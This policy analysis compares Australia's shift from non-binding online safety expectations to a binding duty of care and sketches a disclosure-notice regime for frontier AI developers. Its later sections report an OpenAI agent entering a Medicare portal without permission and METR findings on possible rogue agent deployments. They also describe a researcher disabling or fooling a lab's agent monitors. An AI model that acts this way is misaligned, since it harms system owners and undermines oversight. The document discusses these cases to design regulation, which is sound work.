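Disclosure rules have clearly changed what developers write. Developers published frameworks around the Seoul deadline, and in 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the index's 100 indicators. The index team's requests almost certainly prompted the new information, since companies put it in reports the team had asked for. But publishing training costs for the first time does not in itself change how a company trains its models.

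The evidence for changes in training, testing or release is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models after promising the White House that they would share information with governments. This changed testing, but the evidence shows only that the access followed the promise, which is the lowest of the three levels of evidence applied to social media. Both companies may have wanted the government's expertise anyway, and the other 14 signatories made the same promise but were not credited with giving this access.

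No developer named here appears to have said that it delayed, changed or cancelled a model because of a disclosure rule, and no leaked records show that any did. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The safety teams and auditors under the 2026 accord could be a more substantial change if they arrive on time, but the White House had asked for them directly, so they would be evidence more of the effect of political pressure than of disclosure.

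Disclosure may still have effects that outsiders can't see. Wan and colleagues report that some companies developed internal procedures in 2024 to prepare their answers for the index. Writing a safety framework also makes a company decide in advance which test results would worry it, much as American chemical companies had to add up their emissions before they could report them. An employee might then win an argument about delaying a release by pointing to the published framework, and the developer would have no particular reason to announce that this had happened.

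There are too few frontier developers to compare those that face a disclosure rule with similar ones that don't, although that would give stronger evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all subject to SB 53. The law's US$500 million revenue threshold is a bit like the cutoff Johnson used to measure the effect of workplace safety press releases, but he had a great many employers to compare, and only a handful of frontier developers could be anywhere near the threshold. Following the same developers over time is more promising. California's quarterly summaries could eventually show whether testing has become more thorough, although only state officials will be able to read them.

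## Why Australia replaced its expectations with binding duties

The Expectations had been in force for less than three years when an official review recommended turning them into legal obligations. Delia Rickard, a former consumer regulator, finished the review in October 2024. Parliament passed the resulting law just over two years later.

### What the review found

Rickard (2024) called the Expectations "unenforceable" in the *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*. She accepted that the Expectations, takedown orders, and binding codes and standards had helped many people, but found that together they could not cope with the scale of the problem. Australia's online safety laws had led the world in 2015, but she thought other countries had since overtaken them.

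Her main explanation was that platforms make their money by keeping people online and showing them adverts, and sensational or extreme content often keeps them there. Companies therefore have a constant incentive to be lenient with such content, and the Expectations carry no penalty for doing so.

She also thought companies tended to act late, and only under heavy public pressure. Her example was Meta, which had just announced measures against sexual extortion. She welcomed them, but noted that the problem had been growing for about a decade and that the measures still left out some of Meta's services. One of her four aims was to make companies keep improving when nobody was pressing them. Her criticism of the Expectations is serious because they rely on publicity alone. Meta's case suggests that publicity can work, but journalists choose which harms to cover and then move on to other stories.

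The review is weaker evidence against non-binding standards than it may seem, because Rickard was judging the whole system, parts of which were already binding. She also reported too early to know how the newer measures would turn out. The provisions on generative AI and recommender systems were five months old, and the binding standards that best explain the later improvements in detection tools took effect two months after her report.

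Rickard proposed a duty of care modelled on workplace safety law, which requires employers to prevent foreseeable injuries without waiting for an inspector to list the hazards. Online services would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The largest and riskiest services would also have to assess their risks at least once a year, reduce them, measure how well those efforts worked and report the results. eSafety could write mandatory codes on particular subjects, but it could enforce the duty before any code existed. Following a code would not protect a company that breached the duty.

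She recommended that the largest or riskiest services publish a summary of an annual transparency report, and that eSafety keep its broad power to issue notices demanding reports from any service.

### The government's answer

The Australian Government took about 18 months to respond. In its *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026), it said it would implement or further consider 64 of the 67 recommendations. It fully supported only 21, supported 20 in principle, noted 23 and rejected three.

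The 21 included the duty of care and a maximum penalty of 5% of global turnover or A$50 million, whichever is greater. The government promised that eSafety's reporting powers under the Expectations would "transition with the duty of care", so that oversight would continue.

Several other recommendations bear directly on weaknesses in the notices:

| Weakness | Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|---|
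| Some companies said they had not recorded the figures eSafety wanted | Make companies keep certain records, such as what they have done to comply | Supported |
| eSafety mostly relied on the companies' own answers | Let the regulator order an audit at the company's expense | Supported |
| eSafety rarely saw a service as its users did | Let the regulator investigate with sock-puppet accounts, which hide who is behind them | Supported in principle |
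| Outsiders could not examine recommender systems | Make the largest or riskiest services share data with authorised researchers | Supported in principle |
| eSafety had trouble serving court papers on Telegram | Make major platforms have a contact point in Australia | Supported |

The duty to keep records may be the most useful of these, because a company that must be able to prove it complied will find it harder to say that it never counted something.

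The government moved power away from the regulator on one point, the writing of mandatory codes. Rickard wanted eSafety to write them, but the government supported this only in principle and said that rules it made itself, subject to parliamentary scrutiny, might support the duty instead.

The three recommendations the government rejected would have controlled large platforms more strictly. One would have automatically put every service used by more than 10% of Australians in the highest tier. The government preferred to assign tiers by risk, which avoids burdening a popular but harmless service. It also declined to consider licensing major platforms. Nor would it consider requiring them to have a local presence, because this might conflict with Australia's trade obligations.

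### The law that parliament passed

The government published a draft bill dated 8 September 2026 and accepted comments until 22 September, according to *Digital duty of care* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mallesons. That is two weeks, whereas a minister who wanted to change the non-binding Expectations had to allow at least 30 days.

The lower house passed the bill in October with 23 amendments. The conservative opposition, the Coalition, was against it, so the government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and made a deal with them on 24 November. The Senate passed it the next day by 36 votes to 23, and the lower house then agreed to the final version by 97 to 43, ABC News reported.

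The law takes effect in a year, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). Companies will then have to look for foreseeable risks on their services and reduce them before anyone is hurt. They must protect Australians from seriously harmful material and conduct, such as threats of violence and rape. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) adds that companies must give users under 18 further protection from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders.

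Companies must produce written risk assessments every year and identify major design changes that create new harms. The features they must consider include endless scrolling and popularity meters, which are visible counts of likes or followers. Under the Expectations, risk assessment was only an example of a reasonable step.

The law covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media. Chatbots must not build emotional intimacy with children. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said low-risk services, such as the website of a café or a bookkeeper, were exempt.

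Social media platforms must also let users switch off algorithmic feeds and make the switch easy to find. This closes the loopholes in the optional version, but it still only gives users a choice. The duty of care and the risk assessments might change the feed for everyone who leaves the algorithm on.

Two of the Greens' conditions deal with harm that has already happened. People will be able to sue a platform, individually or in groups, if it breaches its duty of care, and a separate complaints body will offer a quicker route than the courts. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the original plan focused on prevention and gave individuals no dedicated way to seek compensation (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The claims could cover recognised psychological harm linked to addictive features or harmful content, according to Taylor (2026, *Digital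 duty of care laws*).

The Greens also secured higher penalties. The government had accepted the 5% maximum in April, but the bill it introduced had a fixed maximum of A$109.2 million, the figure in Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. The final law allows fines of up to 5% of revenue. For a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue, the fixed maximum equals less than two hours of revenue, while 5% equals about 18 days, or some 240 times as much.

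### What survived from the old system

Australia will drop both the Expectations and the binding industry codes and standards, though the codes and standards have a better record of changing products than the Expectations do. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) scheduled the repeal of the codes for the day the duty of care began, 12 months after the bill became law, so there would be no gap between the two. New takedown powers, including one against apps that make fake nude images, were to start almost at once.

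Part 12A of the draft kept eSafety's power to require transparency reports, and allowed it to ask how effective a company's safety measures were and how the company performed against benchmarks. The answers could be more informative than the "Yes" that companies gave when eSafety asked whether they tested their recommender systems. With a benchmark, eSafety could ask how much harmful material each system recommended in a standard test, and compare the companies' results. It would still have to choose a good benchmark, since companies would have a strong incentive to improve on whatever the benchmark measured.

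The draft set the penalty for not answering at 6,000 penalty units. A penalty unit is a sum that the government raises from time to time so that it need not rewrite every fine in every law. The law firm Lander & Rogers gives its current value as A$364. A court can fine a company five times the stated number of units, so the maximum is 6,000 × 5 × A$364, or A$10.92 million. The old maximum was 500 units, and its dollar value had risen only because the unit had:

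| Maximum for a company that fails to answer | Units | Value of a unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| When X answered late in 2023 | 500 | A$275 | A$687,500 |
| When Rickard reported in 2024 | 500 | A$313 | A$782,500 |
| eSafety's published figure | 500 | A$330 | A$825,000 |
| The old rule at the current unit value | 500 | A$364 | A$910,000 |
| The September draft | 6,000 | A$364 | A$10.92 million |

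The draft would therefore have multiplied the maximum penalty by 12. A fine of that size would badly hurt Chai or Nomi, but it equals about 11 minutes of Alphabet's revenue, compared with less than one minute for the old maximum.

The larger change is that honest answers become riskier for companies. Under the Expectations, a company that admitted to doing nothing about a problem risked embarrassment, and perhaps a case under one of the codes. Under the new law, the same admission could help eSafety prove a breach of the duty of care, with a fine of up to 5% of global revenue, and could also help a user suing the company. If the penalty for not answering stayed as drafted, the maximum fine for a company of Alphabet's size would be more than 2,000 times as high for breaching the duty as for not answering, so a company with a serious enough problem to hide might prefer to refuse.

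Most companies would probably still answer, since a refusal would invite an investigation. But their lawyers will check each reply more carefully, and the replies may become less candid. This makes the bill's other tools more important. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists schemes for giving researchers access to data, and provisions on sock-puppet identities, among the bill's main proposals. Both would let outsiders see what a company's service does without relying on what the company says.

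### The objections

The loudest objection was about free speech. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The US ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms with penalties of up to 5% of revenue would "push platforms to censor lawful speech". The objection has some merit. A platform risks much more by leaving a borderline post online, which could bring a fine or a lawsuit, than by deleting a lawful one, so a cautious company will delete too much.

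Wells replied to the complaint about one part of the law, a tighter definition of content that promotes hatred of women, by saying that it was aimed at content that exposes children to violence and harassment, and that people could still disagree with feminism. The bill also excludes some material from the duty, and the Senate committee's report has separate passages on public health, public interest and religious material. Exclusions help with clear cases, but a moderator who has seconds to decide whether a post is in the public interest may still remove it to be safe.

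A University of Technology Sydney analysis of the September draft (UTS, 2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the duty is too narrow. The duty is unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or freedom of expression, all of which are central to the EU's Digital Services Act. The two criticisms are more compatible than they seem. If platforms had to assess the risk their systems pose to free expression, as the largest ones must in Europe, they would have a legal reason to avoid deleting too much.

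The second dispute was over ministerial power. The Liberal Party, the larger partner in the Coalition, objected that the draft left too much power with the communications minister (Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*). The Senate committee also examined the minister's powers over tools such as the switch for algorithmic feeds. Ministers had also written the Expectations, with little protest, but nobody could be fined for ignoring them, and the same power matters more when the rules are binding. Rickard's plan, under which the regulator would write the codes, would have avoided some of this argument, though the Coalition might have objected to an unelected official instead.

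The most practical complaint about the new duties was that they were vague. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that overly broad definitions would make the law hard to comply with. They also feared it would weaken encryption and predicted frivolous lawsuits. The Expectations, which called only for "reasonable steps", were at least as vague, but a company that misjudged what was reasonable faced no penalty. Now a company needs to know what is reasonable, and it may have to wait for a court to decide. Workplace safety law has used a similar standard for decades, but courts have had that time to work out what it requires.

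Brat also objected to the cost, and said that it would fall disproportionately on American companies. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* summarises the review's answer that a duty of care would bring Australia closer to the main overseas systems and so reduce costs for companies that operate internationally. This is plausible for a company that already writes risk assessments for Europe, but a smaller service that operates mainly in Australia would still face the cost unless it is low-risk and therefore exempt. Wells said that the maximum fine of 5% lay between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6%, and that European courts tended to impose only part of the maximum.

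eSafety's case for stronger law rested on its own experience. The Commissioner had argued before the vote that she could not get key documents from platforms and that company assurances did not show whether safeguards worked. Those complaints support the bill's powers to investigate more directly than they support the duty itself. A regulator with audits and test accounts could have learned far more about companies even if the standards had stayed optional, and Australia never tried that combination.

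Angus Taylor promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. The duty will apply from late 2027, so a new government could abolish it after only a year or so. A company facing an expensive redesign of its feed might wait to see whether the law is repealed.

### Separate rules for frontier AI

The duty of care covers AI chatbots, but it would have been of little use against the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal in June, which the company did not report to the government until September. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.)

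Almost nothing about that incident fits an online safety law. The duty is meant to protect people from harmful content, abusive conduct and addictive features, but the agent caused harm without any user seeing anything harmful. A risk assessment for ChatGPT could cover every danger to teenagers without mentioning that such a breach was possible.

The government therefore planned a separate system under a new regulator, which the prime minister announced on 10 November, 15 days before parliament passed the duty of care. The regulator would enforce six mandatory duties on frontier developers, including incident reporting, independent evaluation and security controls.

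Each of these measures does more than a transparency notice can. Developers would have to report incidents without being asked, outsiders would supply some of the evidence, and the security controls would apply before a model had any users.

Parliament still has to turn the plan into law, and how much it achieves will depend on the details, probably most of all on the definition of an incident. The attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's threshold, and an Australian law with the same threshold might not have covered the Medicare breach either, even though that breach is the reason for having the law. But if the threshold were low, developers might overwhelm the regulator with reports of trivial faults.

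The law will also need to settle which developers it covers, how soon they must report, how large the penalties are and who carries out the independent evaluations. A flat maximum penalty like the one in the first version of the duty of care bill would do little to deter companies the size of Google. Evaluations will be less reliable if developers choose and pay the evaluators than if the regulator does.

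Enforcement against companies based overseas may be harder still. In April the government refused to consider the two measures that would have given it the most power over foreign platforms, a compulsory local presence and a licence to operate. It worried that requiring a local presence might breach trade obligations, and that concern would apply just as much to AI developers. The US government, which objected to the duty of care as a burden on American companies, would probably object again.

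## What a notice regime for frontier models would need

A government could require frontier developers to answer questions like eSafety's before deciding what else they must do. Some parts of the Australian notice would work almost unchanged, but others would need replacing.

### The notice, part by part

Frontier AI would need a new standard, because the Expectations hardly cover unreleased models or the security of model weights. The new standard would have to name these subjects, or a developer could object, as X did, that the questions in a notice had no legal basis. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for safety itself, but argues that reporting requirements should be quite specific because it is fairly clear what governments need to ask. The standard could therefore call in broad terms for reasonable steps to protect weights, while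 a notice asked how many people can copy them.

eSafety chooses recipients partly by counting complaints and users, which would miss a dangerous model that has no users yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. A notice on that basis would cover everything a company had built, including models it never released. But a small company can also do harm, for instance by stripping the safeguards from somebody else's model, so the regulator would need some discretion to question smaller firms.

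The form of the questions in online safety notices carries over best to frontier AI, but a frontier notice should specify how developers calculate any percentage they report. If the regulator asks what share of dangerous requests a model refuses, the regulator has to supply those requests and keep them secret so that developers can't train on them.

Twenty-eight days is a sensible deadline for a long reply that several teams have to compile, but too long for an urgent question. The six-month minimum between periodic reports is too long for most questions about a frontier model.

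Checking companies' answers would need the most work. Officials can open an account and try a companion app, but they can't do that with an unreleased model, so the regulator would need the power to inspect models as well as to ask companies about them.

Much more of each reply would have to stay secret, so the regulator would rely less on embarrassing companies publicly and more on its own reading of the replies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body needs before it receives such information: strong security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Few governments have all of these. When Australia announced its planned AI regulator, Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia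 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

The old penalty is far too small for companies of this size. It should rise with revenue and clearly apply to false answers as well as missing ones.

### A draft notice

Suppose a regulator sent the following questions to a developer with several models in public use and at least one unreleased. The reply would cover the previous 90 days.

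| | Question | Who could check the answer | What to leave out of the public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which unreleased models have your staff used, and since when? | Evaluators with access to the developer's systems | Names and abilities, until release |
| 2 | Which tests did you run of your most capable models' ability to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, with safeguards on and off? Give every result. | A government AI safety institute, by repeating some tests | The test questions, and the tasks at which a model succeeded |
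| 3 | When did a model enter a computer system or take data without permission, including during training and testing? When did you find out, and when did you tell the owner? | The owners of the systems; auditors reading logs | Flaws the owner has not yet fixed |
| 4 | What share of your AI agents' activity did you log, and what share did a person or a monitoring program review within a day? | Auditors, by sampling the logs | How the monitoring works |
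| 5 | How many people and AI agents could copy the weights of your most capable model? When did outsiders last try to steal them as a test, and which weaknesses remain? | Security testers; the national cybersecurity agency | Almost everything except the date of the test |
| 6 | What share of changes to your training process did a human expert review, and how? | Auditors, by sampling the records of changes | Where in the process the company uses AI |
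| 7 | When did you skip, postpone or weaken a step in your safety framework, and who approved it? | Employees; auditors reading internal records; anyone who kept the old version | Security details |
| 8 | Which outside evaluators tested your models before release, for how long, and could they publish without your approval? | The evaluators | Nothing |

Question 6 comes almost directly from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, in which Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose questions about the models that companies use for their own research and engineering. It is one of four questions they would ask first, because they expect the answers to be valuable and easy to provide. A model used this way could insert flaws into code or spoil the training data of its successors, and a human reviewer is one of the few people likely to notice. Question 8 resembles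 one that the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has already put to developers in a voluntary survey.

Question 2 covers results with the safeguards switched off because anyone who stole the weights could switch them off too. Question 3, unlike California's law, has no minimum level of harm, so the regulator would receive many trivial reports, but these would add only a few lines to a quarterly reply.

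Some answers would be more trustworthy than others. An evaluator can easily contradict a false answer to question 8, but a false answer to question 7 might go undetected for years if only three people attended the meeting. For question 3, even an honest company can report only what it has noticed, which is why question 4 covers how hard the company looks.

A developer might respond to these questions by examining its own practices less closely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish details of internal governance could have this effect. The notice reduces this problem by making "we did not test for that" a reportable answer. A frontier regulator could go further and require developers to keep the necessary records from the day it publishes the questions.

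### How fast the answers would go out of date

When eSafety's report on gaming appeared, its newest facts were six months old and its oldest more than 18 months.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June. If OpenAI released every version number in between, it produced a new version about every seven weeks. At that rate, a report on the gaming timetable would come out about four versions after the reporting period ended and 12 after the period began. This estimate is rough because some versions change little and one of these was a specialised coding model. But a yearly notice would still describe models that most customers had stopped using.

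A quicker timetable is possible. METR assessed four developers between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published its findings on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. With a 90-day reporting period, 28 days to reply and nine weeks of review, the facts would be three to six months old at publication. The regulator would have the answers after 28 days and could act on them before publication.

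Even this would be too slow for some facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends detailed periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. The questions in the draft notice divide fairly naturally in this way, so the regulator could ask questions 4 to 8 every quarter and require new answers to questions 1 and 2 whenever a more capable model came into use.

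Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar rule for models used internally, under which companies would report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first. They recognise that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports. As one remedy, they discuss letting companies reply briefly that nothing important has changed, which would also save the regulator work.

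A good reason not to tie every notice to a public release is that a company may use a model for months before selling it, and an agent can misbehave during that time. For this kind of risk, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its launch.

### Whether a notice would have revealed the Medicare breach

The OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it discovered the breach only in mid-August, during a review of its earlier training and testing prompted by the Hugging Face incident in July. By that account, OpenAI took about 58 days to discover the breach and about 26 more to report it.

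The table assumes that OpenAI found the breach on 15 August, that reporting periods followed the calendar, and that the company took the full time allowed.

| Rule | When the government would have heard |
|---|---|
| Duty to report within 72 hours of discovery | 18 August 2026 |
| Duty to report within 15 days of discovery | 30 August 2026 |
| No rule (what happened) | 10 September 2026 |
| Quarterly notice, 28 days to reply | 28 October 2026 |
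| Six-monthly notice, 28 days to reply | 28 January 2027 |

An incident-reporting duty clearly works better than a quarterly notice, provided it covers an incident like this one. A quarterly notice would have been seven weeks slower than OpenAI's belated email. Worse, the reply for April to June would have been due on 28 July, and OpenAI could have stated in good faith that it knew of no such incident. The notice needs a rule that a company must correct an answer within days of learning it was wrong. OpenAI would then have had to correct its July reply in August, making the notice about as fast as the reporting duty.

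A special notice might also have worked well. If a regulator had heard about the Hugging Face incident in July and asked by the end of the month whether OpenAI's agents had entered any other systems, the answer would have been due by 28 August. The regulator would have needed to hear about the first incident promptly, which is another reason for a reporting duty.

None of these rules would have shortened the 58 days in which OpenAI had not noticed, because a reporting duty triggered by discovery does not speed up discovery. Question 4 might have helped if someone had asked it a year earlier, since a company that has to admit it reviews few of its agents' logs may start to review more, but that is speculative.

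The government was slow as well. OpenAI had sent its email to a public inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, checked once a day. Services Australia told the country's cyber intelligence agency five days after the email arrived, and first asked OpenAI for details after 12 days. Any regime needs a contact point with somebody on duty who understands the notices it receives.

Australia now plans a broader incident standard than California's. ABC News reported that it would require rapid notice of "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The Medicare breach would presumably qualify, even though nobody was hurt.

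### Checking what developers say

Charnock and colleagues accept that nobody can confirm a developer's report about its internal models without access to them. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false written answer would count against the developer if the truth came out. This is a fair point about facts that are likely to come out, such as a breach the victim will notice, but it is much less reassuring about a test result that only the company has seen.

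Outside assessors with access can learn things that a company would be unlikely to volunteer in reply to a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before they answer, and gave it unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

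METR acknowledged that any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing, until that company approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned only the removals it thought highly relevant to its conclusions. It said that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected some of its decisions, including which removals to resist. Making participation compulsory would solve the withdrawal problem, because a company that withdrew would be breaking the law. It would also give the evaluator less reason to accommodate the companies.

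In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although they would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. A developer could truthfully answer question 4 by saying that it monitors all its agents, but it would need an attack of this kind to find out whether the monitoring works.

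Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The first matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a regulator that orders audits today would catch careless or clumsy answers but could still miss a lie that a company worked hard to hide.

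Who pays the auditors also matters. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of company accounts in the United States. A simple arrangement would be for the regulator to choose the auditor and the developer to pay.

Employees are the cheapest check on a developer's answers, and perhaps the best one for question 7. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower protection alongside outside assessments. The protection should cover every employee and contractor, not only safety staff. Whistleblowers also need to know what the company told the regulator, so a notice could require the developer to show its safety staff the full reply before sending it and give them a confidential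 way to dispute it. Some employees will stay silent out of loyalty or because they own shares, but an executive who signs a false answer would have to worry that any of them might report it.

### Secrecy, distance and refusal

Some true answers would help an attacker if they were published. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) prepared another survey of AI companies, it told them to leave out anything confidential because it would publish every response in full. This approach is honest and simple, but such a survey cannot cover unrepaired weaknesses in a developer's security.

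Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can usually describe in public how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a specific weakness. They would give details of the safeguards that catch attackers or misbehaving models only to regulators or trusted outsiders, because publishing those details is more dangerous. Kolt and colleagues would share plans for new training runs only with governments, but would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well.

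The regulator would then itself become an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises and taking away only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for auditors. Reading documents on site would be inconvenient for officials and make companies harder to compare, but a thief who broke into the regulator's systems would find much less.

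Overseeing developers abroad is a harder problem. Australia's planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country, which gives the government no hold over a developer with no business there. A developer in China could train a dangerous model and ignore every notice from the Australian government. Countries with larger markets have more leverage, and regulators could share the replies they receive with one another. Kolt and colleagues also suggest giving a developer safety information from its competitors only if it contributes its own. This incentive might attract a cautious foreign company, but a government would hesitate to send details of weapons tests to a rival country.

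Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a regulator could test one without the developer's permission, and could even retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But the developer can't see what other people do with their copies, so it could answer question 3 only for its own use. It also can't recall the model after release. The regulator would therefore have to ask an open-weight developer questions 1 and 2 before release, because the answers would be of little practical use a year later.

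Finally, a company may decide that paying a fine would cost less than answering, as it could have under the September draft of Australia's duty of care law. A frontier law should penalise a refusal to answer about as heavily as the breach an honest answer might reveal. It could also let the regulator presume the worst, treating a developer that refused to describe its weapons tests as having done none. According to Information Age, Australia's planned regulator could penalise a company for refusing independent checks, and the government has accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance".

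A company could still withdraw from Australia, and its model would remain just as dangerous to computers there. A threat of exclusion is therefore most persuasive when several large countries make it together.

### Questions first or duties first

Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue for starting with disclosure. Policymakers who can't see how a technology works can't choose sensible goals for regulating it, let alone write the rules. Their example is the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address general-purpose models at all. A law written without that knowledge can be out of date before it takes effect. Disclosure requirements are also easier to reverse than technical standards, and the answers may reveal that the real problem is one nobody had thought to regulate.

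Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues for binding duties. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI objects that no existing or proposed American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. In its later proposal for a federal law, ARI (2026) calls the technology too consequential to leave largely unregulated. This argument is much stronger for frontier AI than for social media because frontier AI could cause irreversible harm.

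However, ARI's evidence shows that disclosure can reveal a problem without fixing it. Outsiders know about developers' retreats from their commitments because the developers had published those commitments, but publication did not prevent the retreats. eSafety found the same with Discord and Google.

Regulators already know enough to require developers to keep records, protect model weights from theft, report break-ins and admit inspectors. Banks, airlines and weapons laboratories have had comparable duties for decades, so regulators would learn little by waiting. They know much less about which test score should block a release, or how to prove that a model is not hiding its abilities. A binding rule on those subjects might be wrong, or might require a proof that nobody can yet provide. Asking developers questions is more useful there, as long as someone has to decide by a fixed date whether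 the answers justify a rule.

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining the two approaches in an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion, and moves up through warnings and fines to criminal penalties and the loss of a licence only if a company fails to cooperate. It moves back down when the company improves. The severe penalties at the top make persuasion work, because a company that knows refusal can lead to them will usually settle early.

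The Expectations provided only the early stages of enforcement, since eSafety needed other rules to force a change. A frontier version might begin with the draft notice. An unsatisfactory answer would lead to an audit at the developer's expense, then to a binding order to fix the problem, then to a fine based on revenue, and finally to a ban on releasing the model or using it internally.

Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to have access to the regulator's information, so that the regulator could not become too friendly with the industry unnoticed. Giving these groups full access would be unsafe for frontier AI, but a few independent experts with security clearance could do much the same job.

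The pyramid takes time to climb, which is an obvious weakness for frontier AI. eSafety needed more than three years to get a fine out of X, and OpenAI may release over 20 versions of its models in that time. For the gravest risks, the regulator would need to be able to start near the top. A warning letter would be the wrong response if a developer's answer to question 2 showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and its answer to question 5 showed that hundreds of people could copy the weights.
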